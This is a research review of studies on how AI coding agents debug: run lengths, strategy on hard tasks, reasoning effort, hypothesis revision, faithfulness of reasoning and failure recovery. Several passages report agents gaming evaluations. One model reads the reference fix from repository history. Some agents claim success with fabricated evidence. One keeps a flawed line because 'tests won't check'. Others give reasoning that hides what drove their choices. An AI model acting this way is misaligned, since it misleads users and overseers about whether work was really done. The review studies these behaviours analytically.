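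Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each of their 19 agents had longer failed runs than successful ones, by between 14.0% and 111.9%. But agents fail more often on hard tasks, which tend to take more steps whether or not the agent solves them. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared successful and unsuccessful agents on each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The difference then reversed, with successful agents averaging 44.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 39.6. The successful agents took more steps on 263 of the 416 tasks.

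A small invented example shows how both results can be true. A careful agent always takes ten more steps than a hasty one, and each increase in difficulty adds 20 steps for both:

| Task | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 steps, solved | 20 steps, solved |
| Medium | 50 steps, solved | 40 steps, failed |
| Hard | 70 steps, failed | 60 steps, failed |

Each agent's failed runs are longer on average than its successful ones. The careful agent averages 40 steps when it succeeds and 70 when it fails, and the hasty agent averages 20 and 50. But only the medium task has both a success and a failure, and on that task the successful run took 50 steps while the failed run took 40.

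Difficulty alone produces the first result, because failing adds no steps in this example. The reversal also requires the better agent to take more steps. If both agents took the same number of steps on each task, there would be no difference on the medium task.

The reversal does not show that an agent would do better if it worked longer, because comparing agents on one task holds the task constant but not the agent. To test whether extra steps help, researchers would need several runs by the same agent on the same task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent on each task. Their result is a reason not to stop runs merely because they are long, since a limit that cuts off failures would also cut off successes on hard tasks.

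Run length is no better a guide to success with the newest models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 100 tasks that engineers had written for the study, selected to be difficult for current models. The median run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model, and this number had little relation to the score. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, found a similar pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took far fewer steps than other agents, but the difference in patch size was much smaller. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash took more steps, often alternating between small edits and tests, and longer runs did not consistently bring better results.

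### Do agents change strategy on harder tasks?

The two SWE-bench Verified studies seem to contradict each other on whether agents adapt their strategy to the task. Liu and colleagues report that agents explore more widely and change strategy more often as tasks become harder, while Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that each agent applies a fixed strategy whatever the task requires. Both teams studied the same 500 tasks and some of the same models, but they measured difficulty and strategy differently.

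Liu and colleagues measured difficulty by how long human annotators thought a task would take a developer, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. For their claim about fixed strategies, Mehtiyev and Assunção used the number of lines changed in the gold patch. This is a weak measure because a one-line fix can require a long search for the line. They found that patch size correlates only moderately with how hard agents find a task, and that 12 of the tasks no agent solved had short, simple gold patches.

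An agent could therefore adapt to difficult tasks without adapting to large patches. Mehtiyev and Assunção also measured difficulty by the share of agents that solved a task. By that measure, all 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks, with correlations ranging from weak to fairly strong (0.13 to 0.57). So in both studies, agents did more work when a task was harder.

The two studies also use the word "strategy" differently. Mehtiyev and Assunção use it to mean when the agent first edits, how much it edits in the first ten steps and what share of the run it spends on validation, all of which can stay the same in a longer run. Liu and colleagues look at movements between phases, and a longer run has more opportunities for those.

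Suppose an agent follows a completely fixed routine. It reads for six steps, edits for two and tests for two, and if the test fails it starts again. An easy task takes one round and a hard task takes four:

| Measure | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 10 | 40 |
| First edit | Step 7 | Step 7 |
| Edits in the first ten steps | 2 | 2 |
| Share of steps spent on validation | 20% | 20% |
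| Changes of phase | 2 | 11 |
| Returns from validation to localization | 0 | 3 |

The agent's strategy is identical on the two tasks by measures like Mehtiyev and Assunção's, but varies a great deal by measures of phase changes. Yet the agent never judged how hard the task was. It repeated its routine until a test passed, and the table does not show whether it considered a new cause in each round.

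The detailed results from Graphectory fit this explanation fairly well. Liu and colleagues tested how task difficulty relates to measures such as the number of distinct actions, the number of repeated actions and the extent of the code explored. Most of these measures rise with difficulty, but they mainly reflect how much work an agent did. The team broke down shortcuts and returns by whether the agent solved the task, not by difficulty.

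The most direct evidence about strategy and difficulty is a table of common phase patterns. For each scaffold and model, Liu and colleagues looked separately at solved and unsolved runs and at easy, medium and hard tasks. They searched for the longest patterns that occurred in at least 30% of the runs in a group, and listed the most common of these. The patterns do not get longer as consistently as the summary in the paper suggests. Counting the phases in each pattern gives the following:

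| Comparison | More phases | Same number | Fewer phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to medium | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Easy to hard | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

For SWE-agent with Devstral-Small, the pattern in unsolved runs grows from five phases to seven and then nine. With Claude Sonnet 4, the easy and hard patterns have the same number of phases in both scaffolds, for solved and unsolved runs alike. The hard group is also small, because only 45 of the 500 tasks are estimated to take over an hour. If an agent solves ten of them, a pattern has to appear in only three runs to reach the 30% threshold.

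Some evidence suggests that agents do more than repeat a fixed routine. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) applied fixed rules to 2,500 runs on the same 500 tasks, using the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. They flag a "search loop" when an agent searches or reads at least ten times in a row without editing or testing. Search loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks, 49.5% on medium ones and 67.6% on hard ones. The agent with the fixed routine would never trigger this rule, because it never reads for more than six steps at a time. Real agents therefore seem to read for longer stretches when the task is hard. But a longer run is also more likely to contain a long stretch of reading, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

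There is also good evidence that agents have stable habits. Badertdinov and Golubev summarized each of 111 configurations in eight numbers, such as the share of actions spent on reading and how often the agent switched between kinds of action. They left out solve rates, total action counts and the names of tools. They calculated the summaries separately for two halves of the repositories, then tried to match each configuration's summary from one half to its summary from the other. The closest match was the right one 85.1% of the time, against 0.9% by chance. The halves contained different tasks for different configurations, which may have made some matches easier. The summaries are also averages, so an agent could still vary its approach from task to task.

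The results suggest that agents have characteristic ways of working and keep to them for longer on hard tasks, perhaps with longer periods of reading. Plotting Mehtiyev and Assunção's three measures against the human time estimates would test this directly. Agents change phase more times on hard tasks, but this is weak evidence that they plan differently for them, because an agent that only reacts to failed tests would show the same increase.

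### What more reasoning effort changes

Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model uses. Because researchers can change this setting and keep the model, scaffold and tasks the same, its effects are easier to interpret than differences between agents. Badertdinov and Golubev compared four settings for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, on 110 tasks with two runs each. These are the averages at the lowest and highest settings:

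| Measure, per run | Low | Extra high |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 27.1 |
| Changing files | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Running formal tests | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of runs that inspect changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% |

More than half of the extra actions went into exploring and reading, but the share of all actions spent this way rose only from about 46% to 50%, because most other parts of the run got longer too. The small increase in formal tests could be due to chance. The clearest change was in late inspection, when the agent reviews its edits with a command such as `git diff`. This can reveal a mistake in the edit or a forgotten file, but it doesn't run the program, so it produces no new test result that could count against the agent's diagnosis.

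Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found a clearer increase in checking. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the behavior of eight models, and on SWE-Bench Pro all eight verified more at higher effort. This was true of tasks that a model solved at both its lowest and highest effort settings, and of tasks that it failed at both. The difference from the Opus 4.8 result may come from what each team counted. Sun and colleagues include plans to verify something and statements that an output matches what the agent expected, while Badertdinov and Golubev count only tests run through a recognized framework.

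Higher effort settings also lengthen runs on tasks that do not need them. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, its average run grew from 14.7 model calls at low effort to 28.4 at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues compare the setting to a fixed multiplier on computation, rather than a budget that the agent draws on only when needed. This is further evidence that agents do not adjust their effort closely to the task.

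Turning reasoning off can lengthen a run. On tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. It seems to have taken more steps to make up for thinking less in each one. A short run may therefore include a good deal of hypothesis testing that happened in the model's reasoning and doesn't appear in a count of its actions.

An agent that explores more is not necessarily doing more diagnosis, because looking up the answer and searching for the cause of a bug can both appear in the record as reading. In the original SWE-Bench Pro environment, the repository's history can contain the reference fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the commit with that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its solve rate at extra-high effort fell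 from 77.3% to 59.1%.

### What the counts leave out

None of the three large studies systematically analyzes the agents' reasoning, so they can count how often an agent goes back to the code after a failed test, but not how often it has changed its hypothesis about the cause.

Majgaonkar and colleagues also read some runs by hand, including attempts at sympy-12236, a task in which the software gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. SWE-agent's hypothesis was that the code used integer division where it should have allowed fractions, and its patch solved the task. Prometheus instead attributed the error to the handling of symbolic values. When its edits led to recursion errors, it added code to deal with them and went through several rounds of reasoning without reconsidering its first hypothesis. OpenHands made a similar mistake, and its final patch passed the agent's own tests but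 failed one of the benchmark's.

Prometheus's reasoning shows that it was retrying when it repeated rounds, though from the sequence of phases alone it could look like it was adapting to a difficult task. The team chose such cases from tasks that only one of the three agents had solved, so they do not show how common the problem is.

Counts of repeated commands do not fill the gap. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks that involve many tools, reports that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. A coding agent might retry a tool only to correct a mistyped file name, which it could do under any hypothesis about the bug.

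The place where an agent edits is a better clue to what it believes. Shu and colleagues compared failed and successful runs on the same task and looked for the point at which the failed run turned to different functions. This typically happened about 20 steps before the end. Researchers can use this point to find where the diagnosis may have gone wrong, although choosing a different function is not always a mistake.

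On SWE-bench Verified, Majgaonkar and colleagues found that 59% to 67% of failed patches, depending on the agent, changed all the files in the gold patch. Even successful patches changed all the functions in the gold patch only 28% to 32% of the time, so a mismatch does not prove that the diagnosis was wrong. When a failed patch changes the right code, a researcher still has to read the edit and the agent's reasoning to tell whether the agent misunderstood the cause or understood it but wrote a faulty fix.

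## Hand-coded reasoning: how an agent's thoughts follow from test results

Bouzenia and Pradel labeled neighboring thoughts, actions and results by closely reading 120 runs, which contain 2,822 steps in total. They randomly chose 40 runs each from RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, including about 10 successes per agent to match the average success rate of 27%. RepairAgent worked on bugs in Java programs, and the other two on Python tasks from SWE-bench Lite.

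### The labels that bear on revision

The researchers began without fixed labels and created them as patterns emerged, a method called open coding. Six of the labels matter most for revision. They apply either to two consecutive thoughts or to a result and the thought after it. The table gives an example of each and its share of all pairs of that kind, first in successful runs and then in failed ones:

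| Label | Example | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thought to next thought** | | | | |
| Refinement | A plan to study a failing test narrows to one line of it | 14.2% / 13.4% | 13.6% / 9.7% | 27.1% / 24.9% |
| Redundancy | The agent says twice, in different words, that the bug is in function A | 5.2% / 9.8% | 1.8% / 1.6% | 0.0% / 1.2% |
| Divergence | The agent stops looking for the bug and decides to suggest a fix | 4.2% / 6.6% | 5.9% / 8.3% | 2.1% / 1.2% |
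| Contradiction | One thought blames function A, and its neighbor blames function B because of an error report | 1.4% / 1.4% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| **Result to next thought** | | | | |
| Misinterpretation | After an error message, the agent concludes that the bug is gone | 4.0% / 3.3% | 2.8% / 3.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| No influence | New search results arrive, but the agent thinks only about suggesting a fix | 1.7% / 3.6% | 2.8% / 7.4% | 8.1% / 5.7% |

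None of these labels means "revision". The example of a contradiction comes closest. If the agent moves from function A to function B because of the error report, it has revised its hypothesis in response to evidence. But an agent that moved from B to A despite the error report would get the same label. A contradiction can also concern something other than the bug's cause. On the bug Compress_13, RepairAgent wrote at step 5 that its fix had passed all the tests, and at step 6 that the earlier fixes had not worked.

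The most common label for how a thought relates to the result before it is "follow-up", which applies to 60% to 75% of pairs, depending on the agent. Bouzenia and Pradel's example is an agent that responds to a failed test by suggesting a new patch. The new patch could be based on the old hypothesis or a different one, so the label covers both retries and revisions.

The rates also combine test results with search results, file contents and everything else an agent sees, so they don't show how often agents misread a failed test. The version of AutoCodeRover in the study did not normally run tests, which may explain why it has no misinterpretations.

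Some differences between successful and failed runs do suggest that the agents were just retrying. RepairAgent's thoughts were redundant almost twice as often in failed runs as in successful ones. It often repeated that the previous fix had failed and that it needed to suggest a new one, without considering why the fix had failed. For OpenHands, results had no influence on the next thought more than twice as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

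Bouzenia and Pradel write that agents misinterpret or ignore test results more often in failed runs, but their figures only partly support this. In successful runs, RepairAgent misinterpreted results slightly more often, and AutoCodeRover ignored them more often. Some of these percentages represent very few pairs. AutoCodeRover's successful runs are so short that its 2.1% for divergence is probably one pair out of 48.

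### When the action does not match the thought

A thought can name one action while the agent takes another. For example, an agent might decide to run the tests relevant to a bug and then run unrelated ones. If those pass, it may wrongly conclude that it has fixed the bug. Bouzenia and Pradel call this misalignment. It is rare, but more common in failed runs:

| Agent | Misaligned pairs in successful runs | Misaligned pairs in failed runs |
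|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 4.8% |

In the Compress_13 run, for example, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and meant to refine it at step 5, but it submitted an empty fix instead. The correct patch was available by step 6, but confusion from the empty fix kept the run going until step 38.

Only 1 of RepairAgent's 10 successful runs contains a misalignment, compared with 12 of its 30 failed runs. Part of this gap arises because the failed runs were longer (40 steps on average, compared with 22) and so had more chances for a misalignment. Bouzenia and Pradel also write that a single misalignment can cause a failure, but their data show only a correlation. Misalignments might be more likely on tasks that the agent would fail anyway.

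To check whether a step caused a run to fail, researchers can restart the agent many times from just before and just after that step and compare how often it succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for steps that language models had marked as the first mistake in a failed run. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 steps they tested, or at 5 of the 10 steps marked by a human annotator. These labels were for mistakes in general, not misalignments, but the results are a reason for caution about any step that looks decisive to a reader.

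### Four-step patterns in failed runs

Bouzenia and Pradel also assigned each action in a run to one of their eight categories and counted every sequence of four consecutive actions. In RepairAgent's successful runs, fixes alternate with exploration or explanation, and no single pattern dominates. Its failed runs contain many sequences of four fixes in a row. OpenHands's failed runs have more long stretches of exploring and searching, and more cycles of testing and fixing with no other actions in between. AutoCodeRover's successful runs typically combine explanation and exploration before a fix.

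The researchers describe three habits as debugging anti-patterns: repeating the same action without using the result, writing several fixes without testing them, and stopping without properly validating the fix. In some runs, OpenHands wrote a test to reproduce the bug but never checked that the test could reveal the bug.

Four fixes in a row mean different things for different agents. RepairAgent has to test every fix, so it received test results during such a sequence and still did not stop to explore or explain, which looks like retrying. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover could write several fixes without running a test, in which case they got no new evidence about the bug between fixes. Neither pattern shows which hypothesis was behind each fix, and four fixes could in principle assume four different causes.

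### Hypotheses that last longer than two steps

The study's main limitation is that it labels only the changes between neighboring steps. Suppose an agent is working on the invented bug from earlier sections, in which an order is missing from the March report. At step 8 it blames the month's upper limit. It adjusts the limit several times, then decides at step 28 that the time conversion is at fault. An annotator comparing the thoughts at steps 27 and 28 might label the change a divergence, the same label used when an agent stops reading code and starts writing a fix. A reader couldn't tell from this label that the agent had held its first hypothesis for twenty steps, or which of the failed tests in that time counted against it.

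If an agent revises its hypothesis gradually, the labels may not show it. For example, the agent could wonder how the program stores the time, decide to print it, notice that the date is 1 April and then suspect the conversion. Each thought follows from the one before, so every consecutive pair could be labelled a follow-up, even though the agent ends with a different hypothesis. Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that longer connections can be informative, but left them out because they are hard to label systematically.

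The sample is also small and old. With about 10 successes per agent, one unusual run can change a rate noticeably. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, which Bouzenia and Pradel note often made trivial mistakes, so RepairAgent's contradictions and empty fixes are weak evidence about current models. The three agents also used different models, so differences in the agents' behavior may not come from their scaffolds.

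### Following a hypothesis through a whole case

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows each hypothesis until it holds or fails, which avoids the limit on neighboring steps. The study covers eight database incidents that Claude Code investigated over ten days in a system that sends marketing messages at a large technology company. Pinto read the agent's private reasoning and public answers, and counted a hypothesis or fix as retracted if the agent later said it was wrong or a later code change corrected it.

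Five of the eight incidents began with such a false start. In one, the system was sending messages too slowly, and measurements refuted six hypotheses before changing a setting solved the problem. All five incidents depended on several processes running at once, which the agent could not reproduce on its own machine. The agent also could not access some of the evidence directly, and a person had to run its database queries. Pinto found that the wrong hypotheses in these incidents were consistent with what the agent had seen at the time.

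This is good evidence that an agent can drop a diagnosis when measurements contradict it, even several times in one incident. But Pinto's count of false starts includes replaced fixes as well as replaced diagnoses. In one incident, part of the program kept a database row locked while its own next step waited for that row. The agent first tried to release the lock sooner, but the errors continued, with 12 in six minutes. A later fix worked by stopping that part of the program from holding the lock at all. Both fixes address the same lock, so this looks more like another attempt under a roughly correct hypothesis than a revision of the hypothesis. Pinto also directed the agent, so some of the changes of mind may have been Pinto's.

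In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined individual statements in a much larger set of runs. They gave 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks to four models whose full reasoning is visible, then used GPT-5.6 Luna to extract every claim about the task that could be checked against the code, the task description or other documentation. In a manual check of 2,149 extracted claims, 93.3% were correctly extracted and classified.

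The 400 runs yielded 76,537 claims:

| What the claim is about | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% |
| What the task requires | 31.9% |
| How a fix would work | 22.0% |
| Where the existing code falls short, including the cause of a bug | 2.3% |

The last group is closest to what this report calls a hypothesis, and it has only about four claims per run. Wang and colleagues expected this because a task usually has only a few such gaps, while an agent may need many facts to find them. It is therefore normal for a run to state few causes, and they are easy to miss among the roughly 190 other claims.

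Agents often have an idea for a fix early in a run. In 30 to 49 of each model's 100 runs, the first tenth of the run contains a claim about how a fix would work. On one task, Qwen3.6-27B described its fix in step 1 of 63, before running any commands, and closely followed the wording of the task. SWE-Bench Pro descriptions spell out the required behavior in detail, so such early ideas may be less common with ordinary bug reports.

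The reasoning also contains clear corrections. In one run, Qwen3.8-27B assumed that a library treats versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then corrected the assumption when its own check failed. The correction concerned a fact about the library and may or may not have changed the agent's diagnosis. Wang and colleagues did not follow claims from step to step, so they have no count of revisions.

Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability*, traced five repair agents through SWE-bench Verified. A language model summarized each step, and people corrected the summaries. The study mapped the agents' workflows and did not track which causes they suspected, but it found that the tests SWE-agent and a simpler system, Agentless, wrote to reproduce a bug triggered it only 41% to 57% of the time. An agent can therefore reason sensibly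 from a test result that contains no information about the bug.

A good idea of where the bug is also helps an agent write a better test, though a suspected location can make the test worse. In a further experiment with 50 tasks, Ceka and colleagues added likely locations to the prompt for writing tests. The number of tests that reproduced the bug rose from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. On one task it rose from 1 in 30 to 30 in 30, but on another it fell from 17 to 9.

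In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) studied how agents come to understand a code base when they aren't asked to fix anything. Their 408 runs used four models and six repositories. In some runs, the prompt told the agent to treat what it already knew about the project as weak intuition and to rely on evidence in the code. This instruction hardly affected where the agent looked. Its clearest effect, though small, was on the agent's notes and conclusions, which language models judged to be slightly less grounded in the code than those written without the instruction. The agents could save hypotheses as notes, but Zhuo and Liu did not measure how the agents revised them.

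### Whether the stated reasoning drives the action

Counting hypotheses in an agent's thoughts assumes that the thoughts are related to its choices. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the model's answer or action.

One common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model gets an arithmetic problem and a note that a Stanford professor guessed a certain answer. If the model uses the hint but its reasoning presents only a calculation, the reasoning is unfaithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. An agent could similarly take a suspected cause from the wording of a bug report, or from a fix in its training data, and then write an explanation that leaves out that source.

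*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that a model's choice about whether to use a tool can be detected in its internal activity before it writes any reasoning. Changing that activity to favor the opposite choice often flipped the decision, and the model then often justified the new choice in its reasoning instead of resisting it.

But other experiments show that the reasoning text can strongly affect what the model does next. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave small Qwen models pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. In one set of pairs, a model using its own reasoning moved the file in 4 pairs when it was locked and in 37 when it was unlocked. Given the locked history with reasoning written for the unlocked one, the model moved the file in 39 pairs. Changing the history but not the reasoning changed the decision in at most two pairs.

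*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that, in a simple grid world, editing a model's reasoning strongly redirected its preferred action. But the preference usually settled well before the reasoning ended, and changes in whether the model's stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of its changes in action.

These findings are compatible. A sentence in the model's input can steer its next action, even if something other than a test result led the model to write it. If an agent writes that the time conversion is at fault, it probably becomes more likely to edit `loader.py`. The statement is weaker evidence that a test result led the agent to suspect the conversion, as a revision requires.

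Most of these experiments involve small decisions, such as whether to use a tool or move a file. The closest evidence from coding comes from Wang and colleagues, who traced 127 of 188 failed patches to at least one false claim in the reasoning and identified 182 such claims in total. They then replayed each run to the point just before submission and sent the agent a message correcting one claim. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of the 182 replays, usually with a small edit, but only 21 of these corrections solved the task.

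Wang and colleagues conclude that the false claims caused the defects. The replays support this, but an agent given a correct fact about the code might fix the defect even if the earlier false claim hadn't caused it. Comparing these replays with replays where the message only points to the faulty code would help separate the two explanations.

In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim directly linked to a defect. Some defects never came up in the reasoning. In other cases, the reasoning was right but the edit did not carry it out. For instance, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly listed a function that it needed to move to a new file. It deleted the function from the old file and imported it from the new one, but never added it there. Bouzenia and Pradel call this kind of mismatch misalignment, and here it appears in a much newer model.

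An agent can also be open in its reasoning about a doubtful decision. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept a flawed line in one patch, reasoning that "tests won't check". The patch passed, so only the reasoning showed that the agent had noticed the risk.

### Counting hypotheses in text

A count of stated hypotheses is therefore more informative when compared with the edits. If the agent blames the time conversion and then changes `loader.py`, the edit matches the stated hypothesis. If it blames the conversion but moves the month's limit in `report.py` again, its text suggests that it revised its hypothesis, but the edit looks like a retry of the old one. Researchers could count these mismatches separately instead of classifying each as a revision or a retry.

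An agent may change its hypothesis without the text showing it. Many scaffolds record only a brief thought at each step, and developers of commercial models usually hide the full reasoning. Even when the full reasoning is visible, its length varies between models. The newer models in Wang and colleagues' study wrote 3.6 to 3.8 times as much reasoning as their predecessors but made only about twice as many checkable claims. A model could therefore appear to revise more often just because it writes more.

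The prompt can have a similar effect. In *Trust Over Fear* (2026), an agent whose system prompt used a different motivational framing revised its stated hypothesis six times across nine debugging scenarios, while the baseline agent never did. The first agent also investigated more files, so the difference may reflect a real change in how it debugged. But with only nine scenarios, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from better debugging and how much from writing more about it.

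Researchers also have to decide which statements count as hypotheses. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) found that human developers often make speculative remarks that resemble hypotheses but don't quite qualify. Similarly, an agent that writes "maybe this is a time zone problem" and then continues with its original plan may not have adopted that explanation. If researchers counted every such remark, they would record many revisions that never affected the work.

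Another approach is to ask the agent for its beliefs directly. *Theory of Code Space* (2026) has agents write out their understanding of a code base at intervals in a fixed format, though it has not yet evaluated how they revise it. *ANTE* (2026) instructs a coding agent to begin every response by summarizing what it has established and predicting whether the next test will pass, and to state whether it trusts the prediction. Zeller's debugging method calls for such a prediction, but most trajectories lack one. If an agent confidently predicts a pass, sees a failure and then names a different cause, a researcher has much better grounds for calling the change a revision. But the request may itself make the agent reason more carefully than it would in an ordinary run.

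## What agents do after an error: annotated failures and recoveries

Bouzenia and Pradel's labels connect each step only to its neighbors, so they can't show whether an agent eventually corrects a mistaken belief. Finding that out requires following the mistake through the rest of the run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench and compares them with 610 successful ones.

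The runs come from seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted the same 89 tasks in each of three scaffolds: OpenHands, Terminus 2 and MiniSWE, which has a light interface like SWE-agent's. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted annotations for each failed run, and two people then separately read the whole run and decided the labels. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83 for the cause of the failure and at least 0.94 for its timing. Both seem to have started from the same draft, which may have increased their agreement.

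### Three points in a failed run

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run:

| Mark | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that, in hindsight, led to the failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent never got back on course | 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output showing that something was wrong, if there was one | 16 |

The median failed run had 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came early. The median gap between that error and lock-in was only one step, even though the median positions of the two events were about five steps apart. The agent had no step between them in which to correct the error in 39.1% of failed runs, and more than ten in 239 runs.

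Zhao and colleagues mark lock-in where they saw no successful recovery afterwards, even if recovery was still possible. The mark therefore depends partly on what the agent did next. If two agents make the same mistake at step 7 and only one corrects it, at step 20, that agent's run has no lock-in, while the other's may have one at step 8.

A lost run is also hard to recognize while it is happening. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs without their outcomes. When it judged that a run had passed lock-in, it was right 82% of the time, but it identified at most 28.8% of the runs that had. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. It caught more when it had the task's requirements as well as the task's name, because some errors look like normal work unless the reader knows the requirements.

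### A failure without an error message

In one run, GPT-5 in Terminus 2 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history Git tracks. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The terminal printed nothing. The agent's decisive error was to take this to mean that the command had worked, when the agent was still in `/app`, outside any repository.

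The command probably printed no error because of how it is written. If the search finds no repository, the command reduces to `cd .`, which changes to the current folder and always succeeds.

The annotators put lock-in at step 6, when the agent tried to set up a Git branch and began to build the site. The published record shows no output from this step either, which is surprising because Git normally prints an error outside a repository. If an error appeared on the agent's terminal, the failure was less silent than the annotations suggest. From step 7 to step 22, the agent wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. At step 23 it tried to save the work in Git, and Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

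The agent's hypothesis here was about which folder it was in, not about the cause of a bug. For most of the run it saw nothing that contradicted this, so it had no reason to revise the hypothesis and no failed attempt to retry. But it could have tested the hypothesis at step 3 by running `pwd`, which prints the current folder and would have shown whether the agent was in the repository or still in `/app`.

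### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause:

| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | Acted on an unverified assumption (a false premise) | 30.7% |
| | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misread an output or error message | 4.4% |
| | Continued despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
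| | Acted before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Lack of ability (32.8%) | Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Chose a reasonable approach but could not carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Met an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Misuse of information was the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%. False premises and overlooked requirements together accounted for 45.6% of the failed runs. An agent can make either of these errors before it receives any evidence that would call for a revision.

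Each run is labeled only with the cause of its decisive error, so the 4.1% does not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence. If an agent adopts a false premise at step 2 and later ignores three failed tests, its run counts under false premises.

The boundaries between the causes are also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues' main example of a false premise is a MiniSWE run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. The agent tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, but the command was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and eventually built a copy in its home folder instead.

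But the result of the agent's second command was evidence against this conclusion. The command tried to create `/srv/shared` without `sudo` and then create a user group with `sudo`, with `&&` between the two steps. The terminal runs the part after `&&` only if the part before it succeeds. The error message came from the second part, so the agent must already have created the folder in the right place. An annotator could reasonably have said that the agent misread this output or continued despite contrary evidence. Those two causes together account for 8.5% of failed runs, and the true share may be higher if other cases classified under false premises resemble this one.

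### What agents do once a run is lost

For the steps after lock-in, the annotators recorded the activity that took up most of the remaining run. The last column of the table compares these activities with the distinction between retries and revisions:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left | Retry or revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
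| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 | Retry, or revision to another wrong cause |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 | Retry |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 | Neither |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 | Neither |
| Stops soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 | Neither |

At least 15% of the failed runs were therefore mainly retries after lock-in. The figure could be as high as 39%, depending on how many of the agents that repaired the wrong problem had changed their diagnosis along the way. Zhao and colleagues write that these agents kept applying plausible repairs instead of reconsidering the diagnosis, which would make their repairs varied retries. But the definition requires only that the diagnosis was wrong, so this row would also include an agent that revised its hypothesis from one wrong diagnosis to another.

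Retries and wrong repairs together make up 68% of the steps after lock-in, partly because agents that stop or run a few checks take few further steps. Counting steps would therefore show much more retrying than counting runs.

The table cannot include a revision that saves the run, because such a run would have no lock-in. It could include a run where the correct revision came too late, but that revision would be easy to miss because each run gets only one label. If an agent repeated the same approach for 15 steps and found the true cause in its last two, the run would probably be labeled "repeats the same approach".

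The row for useless checks also relies on hindsight. An agent cannot tell that its run is lost, so checking its work is sensible. In the website run, checking the current folder at step 15 might have led the agent to move its files into the repository. If the run had then succeeded, the annotators would have seen the same kind of check as part of a recovery.

### Do successful agents respond to errors more often?

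Agents make errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered. In *Beyond Final Code*, Chen, Ma and Jiang (2025) studied 3,977 runs by eight agents on SWE-bench Verified. The agents solved nearly the same share of tasks whether a Python error appeared during the run (54.6%) or not (54.4%).

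Zhao and colleagues report that signs of an error appeared in similar shares of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But the agent responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. If this contrast is real, it is among the best evidence that success depends on using test results and error messages well.

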